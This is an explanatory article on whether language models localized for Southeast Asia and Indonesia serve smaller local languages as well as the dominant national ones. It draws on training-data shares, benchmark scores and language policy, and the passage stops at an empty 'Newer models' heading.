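# Do AI models built for a region or language favour its dominant group?

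## What is a localized model, and whom can it leave out?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Further training turns it into a system that answers questions, translates and writes. The best-known examples, such as GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Llama, are general models, built for users everywhere. A localized model is one that developers train from scratch or fine-tune for one country, region or language bloc. Governments, universities and companies build them. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted thirty-five for Southeast Asia alone between 2020 and 2024.

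The main reason for building localized models is that training text is spread so unevenly across languages. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026). *BYOL* (2026), a paper on adding languages to existing models, estimates that fewer than 100 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak have enough of a digital presence to influence a modern model. General models therefore tend to make more mistakes outside English, and their values can lean towards the places their text and developers come from. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), cited a study in which many models' answers to opinion polls lined up with Californian political views.

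Localization aims to correct this. But each country has its own dominant and marginalized groups, so a model that suits Indonesia better than GPT does may still suit some Indonesians much better than others. The gains may go mostly to people who speak the official language and share the majority's customs.

### How developers localize a model

Training from scratch gives developers the most control, but it takes far more text and computing power than most of them have. The Carnegie Endowment found that most Southeast Asian developers instead fine-tune a starting model, which is a model somebody else has released. AI Singapore, a national research programme, did train the first version of SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) from scratch, but only 13 percent of the training data was in Southeast Asian languages, while 64 percent was in English.

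Later versions of SEA-LION build on other companies' models. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe how they adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. They began with continued pretraining, in which the model goes on predicting the next word, as in its original training, but on a new mixture of text. Their mixture contained 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with 55 percent in the region's languages, 25 percent in English and 20 percent in computer code. They included English because a model trained only on new material tends to lose old skills. The model gains mostly vocabulary, grammar and facts from this stage.

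Post-training then teaches the model to respond to people. In instruction tuning, it is trained on requests paired with good answers. Ng and colleagues ran one round on about 9.5 million pairs, mostly in English and heavy on mathematics and code, and another on about 7.3 million, of which 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages. Two general models, Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, generated those 5 million. So the localized model learned much of how to answer in Thai or Indonesian from general models, including any tendencies they had.

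Preference tuning comes last. Each training example contains two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Whoever supplies the judgements helps decide what counts as polite, helpful or sensible. Ng and colleagues also merged several versions of the model at different points, combining their internal numbers to recover skills that a training round had weakened.

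Not every project follows this recipe to the end. For the September 2026 release, described in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore started from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and used distillation instead of preference tuning. In distillation, a larger Nvidia model scores the smaller one's answers token by token, and training makes the smaller model's answers more like what the larger one would have written. Each stage also has its own data, so a language can be included in one stage and missing from the next. In this release, Javanese and Sundanese are in the continued pretraining data but not in the post-training data.

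### Many languages, a few, or one

Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes three approaches to building language models, which differ in how many languages one model covers. Massively multilingual models cover a hundred languages or more and mostly come from large American firms. An early example is Multilingual BERT, a 2019 model trained on 104 languages. Regional multilingual models, such as SEA-LION, cover some 10 to 20 languages, usually neighbouring or related ones, and tend to come from universities, governments and nonprofits. Monolingual models focus on a single language, such as Indonesian for IndoBERT. The SEA-LION and IndoBERT examples come from Slator's *Three Things to Help Improve Low-Resource Language AI, According to Stanford*, a trade-press summary of the survey.

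Related languages share words and structure, so a multilingual model can use what it has learned from Spanish when it handles Portuguese. Past some point, though, adding languages makes a model of a given size worse at some it already handled, often the ones with the least text. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. A monolingual model avoids this problem but needs enough text in its one language. Slator notes that where text is very scarce, a massively multilingual model sometimes still does better. Koyejo said that nobody knows which approach is most promising and that it probably depends on what the model is for.

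Building a monolingual model for a country with hundreds of languages also means choosing which language to prioritize. For Indonesia, that language has usually been Indonesian.

### Who counts as a minority in Indonesia?

*One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) reports that Indonesia's 273 million people speak more than 700 languages. Indonesian has about 198 million speakers, Javanese 84 million and Sundanese 34 million, and most of the rest have far fewer. Indonesian is a form of Malay that spread through maritime trade. Nationalists chose it as the common language because it belonged to no colonial power, gave no advantage to the largest ethnic groups and lacked the built-in hierarchy of Javanese. It is now the main language of schools, the mass media and government, although the Carnegie Endowment says most Indonesians do not use it as their main language for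 socializing.

Formal Indonesian is a standard variety, the form of a language that schools, government and formal writing use. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) brings together other features that sociolinguists use to define a standard variety. It is shared across regions, people regard it as the best form of the language, written rules fix it, and institutions enforce it. A dialect is any other regional or social variety. For example, the Javanese word for "how" is *priwe* in the west of Java, *piye* in the centre and *yo'opo* in the east.

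Javanese also has registers, which are forms that depend on the social situation, including who is being spoken to. Friends use casual Javanese, Ngoko, with each other, while speaking to a parent, a boss or a stranger may call for polite Javanese, Krama, in which "how" becomes *pripun*. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025), a set of tests in Indonesian and 19 local languages, includes the same material in both registers. Each version contains more than 3,600 distinct Javanese words, but only 2,130 appear in both. A model that handles "Javanese" may therefore handle only one register of one dialect.

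An internal minority is a group that is a minority within a nation or culture that general models already underrepresent. Models centred on English underrepresent Indonesian speakers, for example, and the 4 million or so speakers of Acehnese, in northern Sumatra, are also a minority within Indonesia. Whether a group counts as the majority in an AI model depends more on its language's place in schools, media and training text than on how many people speak it. Javanese has roughly as many speakers as Italian, yet when Aji and colleagues compared the two Wikipedias, they found more than 3 gigabytes of Italian articles and less than 50 megabytes of Javanese.

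Critics often describe that kind of advantage as hegemony, meaning dominance that seems normal. Indonesian can become the default without anyone forbidding Javanese, because it is the language of textbooks and forms, and after a while it seems neutral.

Platzgummer and colleagues trace this to standardization, which gives some forms of a language legitimacy in public and leaves the rest for private life. They also report an argument that standardization produced the large, uniform bodies of text that language models need in order to work. Research on general models offers a parallel between nations. *Same question, different history* (2026) examines whom models credit with contested inventions. The models named dominant English-language figures in almost any language, while less prominent claimants from elsewhere fared better when the question was in their own language. Someone who asks in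 English therefore gets the dominant account by default and may never learn that there is another.

### Four ways to lose out

"Leaving a group out" can mean several different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A localized model may leave a group out simply because its training data doesn't include the group's language. Aji and colleagues found that most of Indonesia's local languages have no Wikipedia, and that the smallest ones are mainly spoken and seldom written. Coverage can also be partial. *SEA-LION-v4.8* used no dedicated Filipino text in continued pretraining, yet the larger model's Filipino score rose from 66.92 to 71.01. Its developers attribute the improvement to transfer from other languages and better multilingual skills in general, though the post-training data did contain Filipino.

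A model that includes a language may still handle it worse than others. In one early test cited by the Carnegie Endowment, ChatGPT correctly translated 19 of 30 sentences from English into Indonesian and none of the 30 into Sundanese. That was a general model that has long been superseded, but a list of supported languages can still hide such differences. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026), a conceptual paper on the Hakka language in Taiwan, similarly argues that a model may nominally produce a minority language but spell it inconsistently and mix in words from the dominant language.

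A model can also write a language well but present the majority's norms as everyone's. It might answer in flawless Sundanese but describe a wedding as people in the capital would hold it. Aji and Cohn found a similar problem in COPAL-ID, a hand-written test of everyday reasoning about Indonesian life. Its questions focused so heavily on Jakarta that Aji and Cohn removed some before translating the rest. This fault in the test isn't direct evidence about any model, but a model could have scored well on "Indonesian" culture largely by knowing Jakarta's.

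Finally, a model may portray the group stereotypically. Giving it more information does not always prevent this. Chang cites experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which web search improved models' scores on factual questions about culture but could also increase stereotypical judgements. More Sundanese text might fix a model's coverage of Sundanese without changing how it describes Sundanese people.

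No benchmark can establish some critics' stronger claim that models will cause people to abandon their languages, because that is a claim about society. People were abandoning languages long before chatbots. In Aceh, 89.93 percent of the generation born before 1945 used a regional language, compared with 64.36 percent of children born from 2013 on, according to 2020 census figures in *Penggunaan bahasa daerah Aceh mulai ditinggalkan generasi muda*, a report by Indonesia's national news agency, ANTARA. One more ordinary cause, according to Aji and colleagues, is that parents speak Indonesian to their children because they believe it will help the children at school and at work.

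Models could still add to the pressure. Chang proposes that people who are able and willing to use a minority language will switch to the dominant one more often when AI tools work badly in the minority language. Testing this would require tracking people's language use over time and controlling for their proficiency in each language and their initial preference. Chang treats existing studies of models only as evidence that this mechanism is plausible.

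### The majority gap

Whether localization itself favours the majority is easier to test. Take a model's score for the majority variety or group, and subtract its score for a smaller one on the same task:

g = score(majority) − score(minority)

This is the majority gap. A large gap in a localized model does not show that localization caused it, because the starting model may have had the same gap or a worse one. Localization favours the majority in relative terms only if

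g(localized) > g(starting model)

The change in the gap equals the majority's gain minus the minority's gain, so the test comes down to who gained more. Some invented scores out of 100 show how the results can differ:

| Invented case | Starting model: majority, minority | Gap | Localized model: majority, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 40 | 20 | 80, 50 | 30 |
| B | 80, 30 | 50 | 85, 45 | 40 |
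| C | 70, 40 | 30 | 60, 38 | 22 |

In case A the minority's score rises by 10 points and the majority's by 20, so speakers of the smaller language have a better tool than before but are further behind. In case B the localized model has a gap of 40 points, down from 50 in the model it was built from. In case C the gap narrows but both groups end up worse off, so looking at the gap alone would be misleading.

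Published scores for the larger *SEA-LION-v4.8* model are 73.10 in Indonesian and 56.35 in Tamil, up from 70.78 and 21.83 for the Nemotron model it started from. The gap between the two languages fell from 48.95 points to 16.75, so in this case localization helped the lower-scoring language far more. But Tamil is an official language of Singapore, and none of the seven languages in the evaluation is a local language of Indonesia. The scores therefore don't show whether localization helps speakers of languages such as Javanese or Acehnese.

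Whether adaptation appears to narrow or widen the gap between languages also depends on which two versions of a model one compares. When Ng and colleagues adapted Llama, the gap between Indonesian and Tamil on language tasks fell from 36.10 points in the starting model to 16.89 in the finished one. But the preference-tuning round widened the gap from 23.79 to 28.46 before the final merge narrowed it.

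The test has some practical limits. If the majority's score is already close to the maximum, the gap can hardly widen, whatever the localization did. The questions for the two groups must be equally hard, so parallel translations like Aji and Cohn's are especially useful. Where a high score is bad, as with a count of stereotyped answers, the subtraction must be reversed. A localized model trained from scratch has no starting model, and the nearest substitute, a general model of similar size, will differ from it in many ways besides localization. A study that tests only general models may reveal a gap that localized models could inherit, but it cannot show how localization changes that gap.

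## Who decides which languages a regional model covers?

The funders and developers of a localized model choose its languages before training begins, and they usually choose only a few. This leaves out most of a region's languages, and researchers can measure a majority gap only between languages that the model handles.

Southeast Asia is a useful place to compare these choices because it has many projects and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, more than 1,200 languages. The table gives six examples. The SEA-LION entry is based on AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026). SeaLLMs comes from a research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, whose *SeaLLMs 3* lists the languages of the third generation. Two Indonesian companies started Sahabat-AI ("close friends" in Indonesian): GoTo, which runs transport, delivery and payment apps, and Indosat, a telecoms operator. They announced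 its version with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) in GoTo's *Sahabat-AI Gets Smarter* (2025). A sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), covers GoTo's model of October 2026.

| Project | Sponsor | Version | Languages | Languages spoken in the territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore, with government money | v4.5, May 2026 (v4.8 followed in September) | English, Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | Over 1,200 (Southeast Asia) |
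| SeaLLMs | Alibaba | Third generation | English, Chinese, Burmese, Indonesian, Javanese, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese | Over 1,200 (Southeast Asia) |
| Sailor | SEA AI Lab and the Singapore University of Technology and Design | First version, April 2024 | English, Chinese, Indonesian, Lao, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese | Over 1,200 (Southeast Asia) |
| Sahabat-AI | GoTo and Indosat | 70 billion parameters, June 2025 | Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese, Batak and some international languages | Over 700 (Indonesia) |
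| GoTo's newer model | GoTo | 27 billion parameters, October 2026 | Indonesian and four regional languages | Over 700 (Indonesia) |
| PhoGPT | VinAI | First version, November 2023 | Vietnamese | Over 100 (Vietnam) |

Almost every language these projects name is the official or national language of some country. The exceptions are Javanese, Sundanese, Balinese and Batak, all from Indonesia.

Speaker numbers explain the choices less well. Version 3 of SEA-LION supported Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, which has about 17 million people. It did not support Javanese, which has about five times that many speakers. Tamil was probably included partly because it is an official language of Singapore, which pays for the model.

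Version 3 of AI Singapore's model supported eleven languages, including Khmer and Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos, but AI Singapore mentions neither in its list for version 4.5. The list begins with the word "including", so the training data may still contain some of both. A general model can also cover a local language that regional projects leave out. Multilingual BERT, the general model from 2019, included Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra, but none of the five projects in the table that name their languages does.

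### How Sahabat-AI divided its data

The developers of Sahabat-AI published how much text they used in each language, a level of detail few projects provide. The figures are for an early version with 9 billion parameters, which GoTo and AI Singapore built on SEA-LION version 3. AI Singapore had built that model on Google's Gemma 2.

GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1* gives the mixture for continued pretraining, about 50 billion tokens. Indonesian made up 55 percent, Javanese 3 percent and Sundanese 3 percent, and nearly all the rest was English and computer code. For the next stage, instruction tuning, NVIDIA's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* (2025) lists about 448,000 pairs of requests and answers in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English. Here are those amounts beside the speaker numbers that Aji and colleagues reported:

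| | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 198 million | 84 million | 34 million |
| Text before repetition, in tokens | 28 billion | 0.92 billion | 0.39 billion |
| Text after repetition, in tokens | 28 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Tokens per speaker, after repetition | 141 | 18 | 44 |
| Instruction pairs | 448,000 | 96,000 | 98,000 |
| Instruction pairs per 1,000 speakers | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

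The developers had about 30 times as much Indonesian text as Javanese and 72 times as much as Sundanese. To make up some of the difference, they showed the model the Javanese text 1.6 times on average and the Sundanese text 3.8 times, but repetition adds no new words or facts. The real difference may also be larger. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the software that divides text into tokens tends to split less common languages into more pieces, so a billion tokens of Javanese probably contain fewer words than a billion tokens of Indonesian.

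Javanese and Sundanese had the same amount of text and almost the same number of instruction pairs, although Javanese has two and a half times as many speakers. The developers seem to have aimed for equal data per language rather than per speaker. That is reasonable, because a model needs a certain amount of text to learn a language no matter how many people speak it. As a result, Sundanese had the most instruction pairs per speaker, although Indonesian, the majority language, had far more text per speaker than either of the others. Many Javanese and Sundanese speakers also use Indonesian, so some of the Indonesian data serves them too.

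Even a small share of the training data can help a language. On the developers' own tests, the instruction-tuned model did better in Javanese and Sundanese than Gemma 2 of the same size. But Indonesia's other local languages had no dedicated data. For following detailed instructions, the developers tested the model only in Indonesian, saying that they were still preparing Javanese and Sundanese versions of that test.

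The developers also describe the models as made for the "Indonesian language and its various dialects", but Javanese and Sundanese are separate languages. The wording doesn't affect the training, but it makes these languages sound like parts of the national language.

The 70-billion-parameter version added Balinese and Batak in June 2025. Batak is a group of related languages, and GoTo did not say which ones the model covers. The October 2026 model covers Indonesian and four regional languages, the same number as in June 2025.

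### What decides the list

The most obvious constraint is the amount of text available for training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that schools do not teach many of the region's languages, that their speakers often have no shared written standard, and that people mix several languages in one conversation. It also cites an assessment that 440 of Indonesia's languages are endangered. As people stop using a language, they produce less new writing to train a model on.

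But text alone doesn't explain why a model covers one small language and not another. Balinese and Buginese, a language of southern Sulawesi, both have long written traditions, and an Indonesian project has collected new data in both with the help of their speakers. Of the two, Sahabat-AI added only Balinese.

University partners may have influenced which languages Sahabat-AI covered. When it covered only Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, the four universities that the developers named as partners were all on Java. By the time they added Balinese and Batak, they had also brought in Udayana University, on Bali, and the University of Sumatera Utara, in the province where most Batak people live. GoTo does not say that the new partnerships led to the new languages. Still, a university can supply texts, students who speak the language and people able to check the answers, so a language without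 such an institution would be harder to add.

Companies also consider customers when choosing languages. Lim (2025), in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’ that can chat*, explains why Indosat might want to go beyond the national language. It has nearly 100 million customers, and most mobile subscriptions in Indonesia are prepaid, so people can easily cut their spending when money is tight. A model in local languages could reach rural Indonesians who speak neither English nor Indonesian and get them to use more mobile data. Their questions would also help Indosat improve the model. GoTo uses Sahabat-AI to interpret searches in its food-delivery app, and more of those searches now end in an order, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*.

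These incentives favour Javanese, which has tens of millions of potential customers. They do much less for a language with 50,000 speakers, because its text takes about as much work to collect and check but the possible revenue is tiny. The Carnegie Endowment argues that in schools, models in a few of the larger local languages could help a few million Indonesian children but would hardly narrow the gap for the hundreds of languages that remain.

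Official-language law usually acts more slowly, through schools. Malaysia's constitution names Malay as the national language, and in the 1970s the government made it the language of instruction in all schools. In Vietnam, official policy recognizes minority languages, but schools strongly favour Vietnamese. The Carnegie Endowment links this to high dropout and failure rates among Hoa, Muong and Tay pupils. Decades of such policies help build up the official-language text that developers later train on. PhoGPT concentrates on Vietnamese, and the Malaysian model MaLLaM concentrates on Malay.

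Law can help smaller languages in the same way. In the early 2000s Indonesia's national curricula required schools to teach local languages such as Javanese and Sundanese, with teaching and assessment materials for them. Javanese and Sundanese were the first two regional languages Sahabat-AI covered. They are also the two largest, so it is impossible to say how much the school policy contributed.

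Money is a smaller obstacle to adding a language than the big laboratories' spending suggests. Singapore has put S$70 million into a programme with two national models, one of them SEA-LION, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). Adapting an existing model can cost far less. For the 9-billion-parameter Sahabat-AI, continued pretraining took 32 Nvidia processors seven days, and the later stages took eight processors about six hours. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000, its founder says in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026). These figures leave out the cost of the starting models, which other companies had already paid. For a language with little writing, finding text and people to check it is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

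### Language models and statehood

Governments justify national models mostly as a way to depend less on other countries, and rarely by the needs of small languages. In Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026), Indonesia's deputy minister for digital affairs, Nezar Patria, says that middle powers want their own AI because mastery of the technology will become a "choke point" through which major countries keep their dominance. His idea of sovereignty extends from electricity and chips to finished applications. Gordon finds that the aims of "sovereign AI" vary by place: Europe wants to keep personal data at home, the Middle East and much of Asia want to build up local industry, and smaller economies want protection from being cut off by a foreign supplier. Indonesia could achieve all these aims with a model that handled only Indonesian.

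The most direct account of the link between states and languages is Kayser-Bril's (2026) essay *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that follows automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that a state needs a common language to tell its population what it has decided, so building states long meant building languages. Officials and scholars often codified the national language only after the state existed, as with Montenegrin, and then commissioned dictionaries and collections of texts. Governments now want language models for similar reasons. In January 2026, the head of Serbia's e-government services called a new national model an instrument of "state sovereignty".

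Spending on language resources has grown accordingly. Slovakia has given its national text collection about €30,000 a year since 2002. Estonia now invests close to €1 million a year in dictionaries, text collections and similar resources, and Lithuania almost €10 million. Of the investors Kayser-Bril identifies, Spain is the biggest relative to its budget. In 2022, it set aside €1 billion over five years.

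Spain's plan covers Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan as well as Spanish. It explicitly aims to dominate AI services in Latin America, and Kayser-Bril suggests that including the regional languages may also be a way for Madrid to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence. So nation-building can lead a government to include minority languages or to leave them out. The four minority languages in Spain's plan have official status in their regions and the support of regional governments, which most of Indonesia's small languages lack.

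Indonesian leaders also mix the two themes. When GoTo and Indosat launched the larger Sahabat-AI, Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan, who chairs the National Economic Council, called data sovereignty "a matter of national independence in the digital era" but also praised AI that reflects the country's diversity of languages and cultures. By December 2026, officials were emphasising investment in their statements. Prayoga's report on the digital ministry's search for foreign partners, *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini* (2026), treats GoTo's newest model as a sign of national progress.

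The statehood argument explains why official languages dominate the lists better than it explains any single developer's decision. GoTo wants better food searches, regardless of what the government says about independence. Developers also have a practical reason, unrelated to nationalism, to start with the national language. Indonesian reaches nearly three-quarters of the country's people, far more than any local language, and for most local languages a developer would first have to create the training data.

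How good that case is depends on what the model is for. If the aim is to reach as many people as possible, Indonesian should come first. But developers usually say they want to help people underserved by general models, and ChatGPT could already handle Indonesian, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese by 2024. Indonesian speakers therefore had an imperfect alternative, while people who speak only a smaller language gain little from another Indonesian model.

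In GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, Mark Pereira, speaking for AI Singapore's project, says that SEA-LION won't suit everyone. The developers publish it openly so that others can adapt it. GoTo did so for Sahabat-AI, adding Javanese and Sundanese to a version of SEA-LION that supported neither. Adding the next language might also take a lot of outside help. Although GoTo is one of Indonesia's largest technology companies, the developers' credits for the 9-billion-parameter Sahabat-AI model list 28 people from AI Singapore and 10 from GoTo.

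### Who benefits from coverage?

A model that handles a language can help its speakers, for example by letting a clinic answer patients in that language, but it can also let other people, such as the police, read and search their messages. Kayser-Bril reports that the development of a model fluent in Romani, which no government funded, has raised fears of eavesdropping and heavier policing among Roma. The essay describes no case in which police have used the model, but the fears have historical grounds. In the mid-1930s Moscow allowed minority languages to stay in print but required every language in the Soviet Union to use the Cyrillic alphabet, because it regarded other alphabets as seditious.

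Kayser-Bril suggests that poor coverage may protect some communities. For years, enthusiasts filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with nonsense from bad translation tools. This spoiled some of the little Greenlandic text available for training, which may have made it harder for foreign powers to analyse intercepted messages or produce convincing disinformation in the language.

GoTo says that all the data and processors used to serve Sahabat-AI stay in Indonesia or on users' own servers. That may keep a Batak speaker's questions away from foreign governments, but it does not in itself limit what Indonesian authorities or the companies could do with them. Judging the risk requires knowing who can read the questions, how long the companies keep them and under what law the police can ask for them, and a list of supported languages does not include that information.

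Coverage can also bring outsiders' ideas into a language. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some indigenous communities have no established words for greenhouse gas emissions, so people collecting data in their languages have had to invent some. The new terms bring outside explanations of climate change, which readers could easily mistake for the community's own ideas because they appear in its language.

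A regional model may also reproduce political views from the model it was built on. AI Singapore built SEA-LION version 4.5 on Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and trained it further on the output of a larger Qwen model. The Carnegie Endowment reports a concern that Qwen's answers may reflect the Chinese government's political sensitivities, but it cites no test of SEA-LION. If the concern is right and AI Singapore's own training did not remove the effect, a Burmese speaker could get fluent answers in Burmese that reflect neither Burmese nor Singaporean opinion.

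Speakers have little formal say in which languages a regional model covers. Sahabat-AI's developers invite researchers, programmers and "language enthusiasts" to report faults, share data and propose new tests through an online form. A Buginese speaker could use the form to offer text, but it doesn't let anyone vote on which language to add next.

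## Do regional models serve the smaller languages of their own countries?

In tests on Indonesia's local languages, localized models have mostly scored higher than the models they were built from, even in some languages their developers had no dedicated data for. But the gains are uneven, and a large general model often scores higher than the localized ones.

### Testing twenty languages

LoraxBench, Aji and Cohn's set of tests, covers Indonesian and 19 local languages, the smallest of which is Ambonese Malay, with about 200,000 speakers. It includes casual and polite versions of Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, which brings the total to 23 sets of questions and about 85,000 test items.

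Each set has up to six tasks. In reading comprehension, the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and in open question answering it gets the same question without the passage. In natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It picks the more likely of two causes or effects in causal reasoning, and the option that fits Indonesian customs in the cultural questions. The last task is translation from the local language into Indonesian.

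Aji and Cohn started from questions written for Indonesian, because tests translated from English often deal with things unfamiliar in Indonesia. They hired professional translators who were native speakers of each language, and a second native speaker checked every entry. The six tasks mostly measure understanding, so a model could do well on all of them and still write poor Madurese.

Aji and Cohn tested general models such as Gemma, Qwen and Gemini, Southeast Asian models such as SEA-LION, SeaLLMs and Sailor2, and two Indonesian models, Sahabat-AI and Cendol. The models generally did better in Indonesian than in the local languages, and the researchers found no clear lead for region-specific models over general ones.

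That finding is weak evidence about localization itself, because the models in each group differ so much in size and base model. On a test of causal reasoning in casual Javanese, where guessing would score 50 percent, Cendol, built from Meta's old Llama 2, scored 50.1 percent, while Sahabat-AI, derived from Gemma 2, scored 79.7 percent.

### Gemma before and after localization

A fairer test compares Gemma 2 with SEA-LION v3, which was built on it, and Sahabat-AI, which was built on SEA-LION v3. The versions in LoraxBench all have 9 billion parameters.

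The table shows their scores in the casual registers. Each cell gives Gemma 2 first, then SEA-LION v3, then Sahabat-AI. The translation scores measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 72.3 / 72.9 / 79.7 | 65.5 / 70.1 / 78.1 | 58.9 / 64.1 / 69.9 |
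| Language inference | 64.5 / 73.2 / 72.6 | 65.3 / 74.1 / 71.2 | 49.7 / 55.1 / 53.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.1 / 62.5 / 76.5 | 72.8 / 63.6 / 75.4 | 66.4 / 58.4 / 71.7 |
| Open questions | 8.1 / 23.4 / 23.3 | 9.4 / 22.1 / 22.6 | 5.4 / 18.2 / 20.3 |
| Translation | 77.6 / 78.3 / 80.4 | 72.2 / 73.5 / 75.4 | 59.5 / 61.2 / 63.4 |
| Cultural questions | 59.4 / 65.9 / 72.4 | 61.6 / 60.0 / 71.8 | 43.1 / 40.4 / 51.0 |

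Sahabat-AI beat Gemma 2 on every task in all three languages. Its developers had no dedicated Madurese data, yet its Madurese scores rose by nearly 8 points on average, about as much as its Sundanese scores. Training on Indonesian and on neighbouring languages evidently helped.

Javanese gained slightly more, about 9 points, so the model improved for Madurese speakers but left them a little further behind Javanese speakers. The gap widened on four tasks and narrowed on two. It changed most on cultural questions, where it grew from 16.3 points to 21.4.

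SEA-LION v3 had more mixed results. It did better than Gemma 2 on language inference and open questions, but worse on reading comprehension in all three languages and on cultural questions in Sundanese and Madurese. It officially supports none of the three, so Sahabat-AI's Javanese and Sundanese data probably explains some of the difference between the two models, but their post-training also differed. Aji and Cohn describe Sahabat-AI's lead over the other models as slight, and conclude that how developers continue a model's training matters a great deal.

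Two of the differences may partly reflect how the tasks work. An answer to an open question counted as correct if it contained the expected words anywhere, which favours models that give long answers. SEA-LION's drop in reading comprehension did not recur when *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) ran the same two models on a different reading test. On that test, SEA-LION scored 65.2 in a group of less-resourced languages that included Javanese and Sundanese, compared with 57.1 for Gemma 2.

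In LoraxBench, the best model for Madurese was usually a general one. Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the local model Sahabat-AI in casual Madurese on five of the six tasks, scoring 63.3 to 51.0 on cultural questions.

### Resemblance to Indonesian

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well models handle a language. In LoraxBench, models do relatively well in Banjar (about 4 million speakers) and Musi (about 3 million), but Buginese (about 4.3 million) is one of their weakest languages.

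The most likely reason is that Banjar, Musi and Indonesian are all closely related to Malay, so a model can reuse much of what it learned from Indonesian text. Aji and Cohn give a similar explanation for Betawi, the local language of Jakarta, which closely resembles Indonesian and often appears in Indonesian slang on social media. Buginese has much less in common with Indonesian. So models serve some small languages well largely because those languages are similar to the dominant one.

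The similarity can also mislead a model. When Aji and Cohn told models that a local language shared grammar and vocabulary with Indonesian, scores fell. They suspect the cause was false friends, words that look alike but differ in meaning. Han and colleagues found an example in the Philippines, where *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, a more widely spoken language. Some models given maths problems in Ilocano began reasoning about bodies and health.

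### Casual and polite Javanese

Models almost always did better in casual Javanese than in polite Javanese. People use casual Javanese in everyday conversation, and most of the Javanese Wikipedia is written in it, so models' training data contains far more of it. Sahabat-AI scored about 9 points higher than Gemma 2 in both registers. The average gap between the registers was therefore almost the same, 2.7 points for Gemma 2 and 2.6 for Sahabat-AI.

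Sundanese and Madurese show no such consistent pattern. Aji and Cohn point out that speakers of these languages use their polite registers more often, including online. Gemma 2 translated polite Sundanese better than casual, scoring 80.5 against 72.2.

These scores measure whether a model understands a register, but not whether it uses the right one when it answers. A model could understand polite Javanese perfectly and still reply to a grandmother in the informal register used between school friends.

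### Mathematics in four languages

Aji and Cohn published exact scores only for the three languages with two registers, and charts for the rest. The gap between Indonesian and local languages before and after localization is easier to measure with *MATH-IDN* (Xiao, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 translated its 500 competition-style maths problems from English into Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Buginese, and native speakers then rated and corrected the translations.

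One of the models they tested was a version of SEA-LION descended from Llama 3.1, which they also tested. Here are the percentages of problems each solved:

| | English | Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Buginese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 60.8 | 48.4 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| SEA-LION v3.5 (8 billion parameters) | 61.2 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 48.6 | 42.0 |
| Gain | 0.4 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

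English scores barely changed, which suggests that most of the improvement came from handling the region's languages better, not from learning more mathematics. Javanese and Sundanese scores rose more than Indonesian scores, so their gaps with Indonesian narrowed. The gap between Buginese and Indonesian widened from 9.4 points to 15.8. Buginese scores rose by only 15 problems out of 500, which could be chance.

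Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, general models of similar size, still beat the regional model in Sundanese and Buginese, and in Javanese the three scored within about a point of each other. Bakpia, a small model made for Javanese, solved 27.4 percent of the problems in Javanese and 39.8 percent in English.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the models were failing at the mathematics or at understanding the question, by having GPT-4.1 translate the local-language problems into English first. SEA-LION's score on the Buginese problems rose from 42.0 to 58.2 percent, close to its score on the original English, so it could do most of the mathematics but had trouble with the language. The translation may have been unusually easy for GPT-4.1 because it had produced the first draft of the Buginese. Text that a Buginese speaker wrote from scratch might be harder to translate.

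### Newer models

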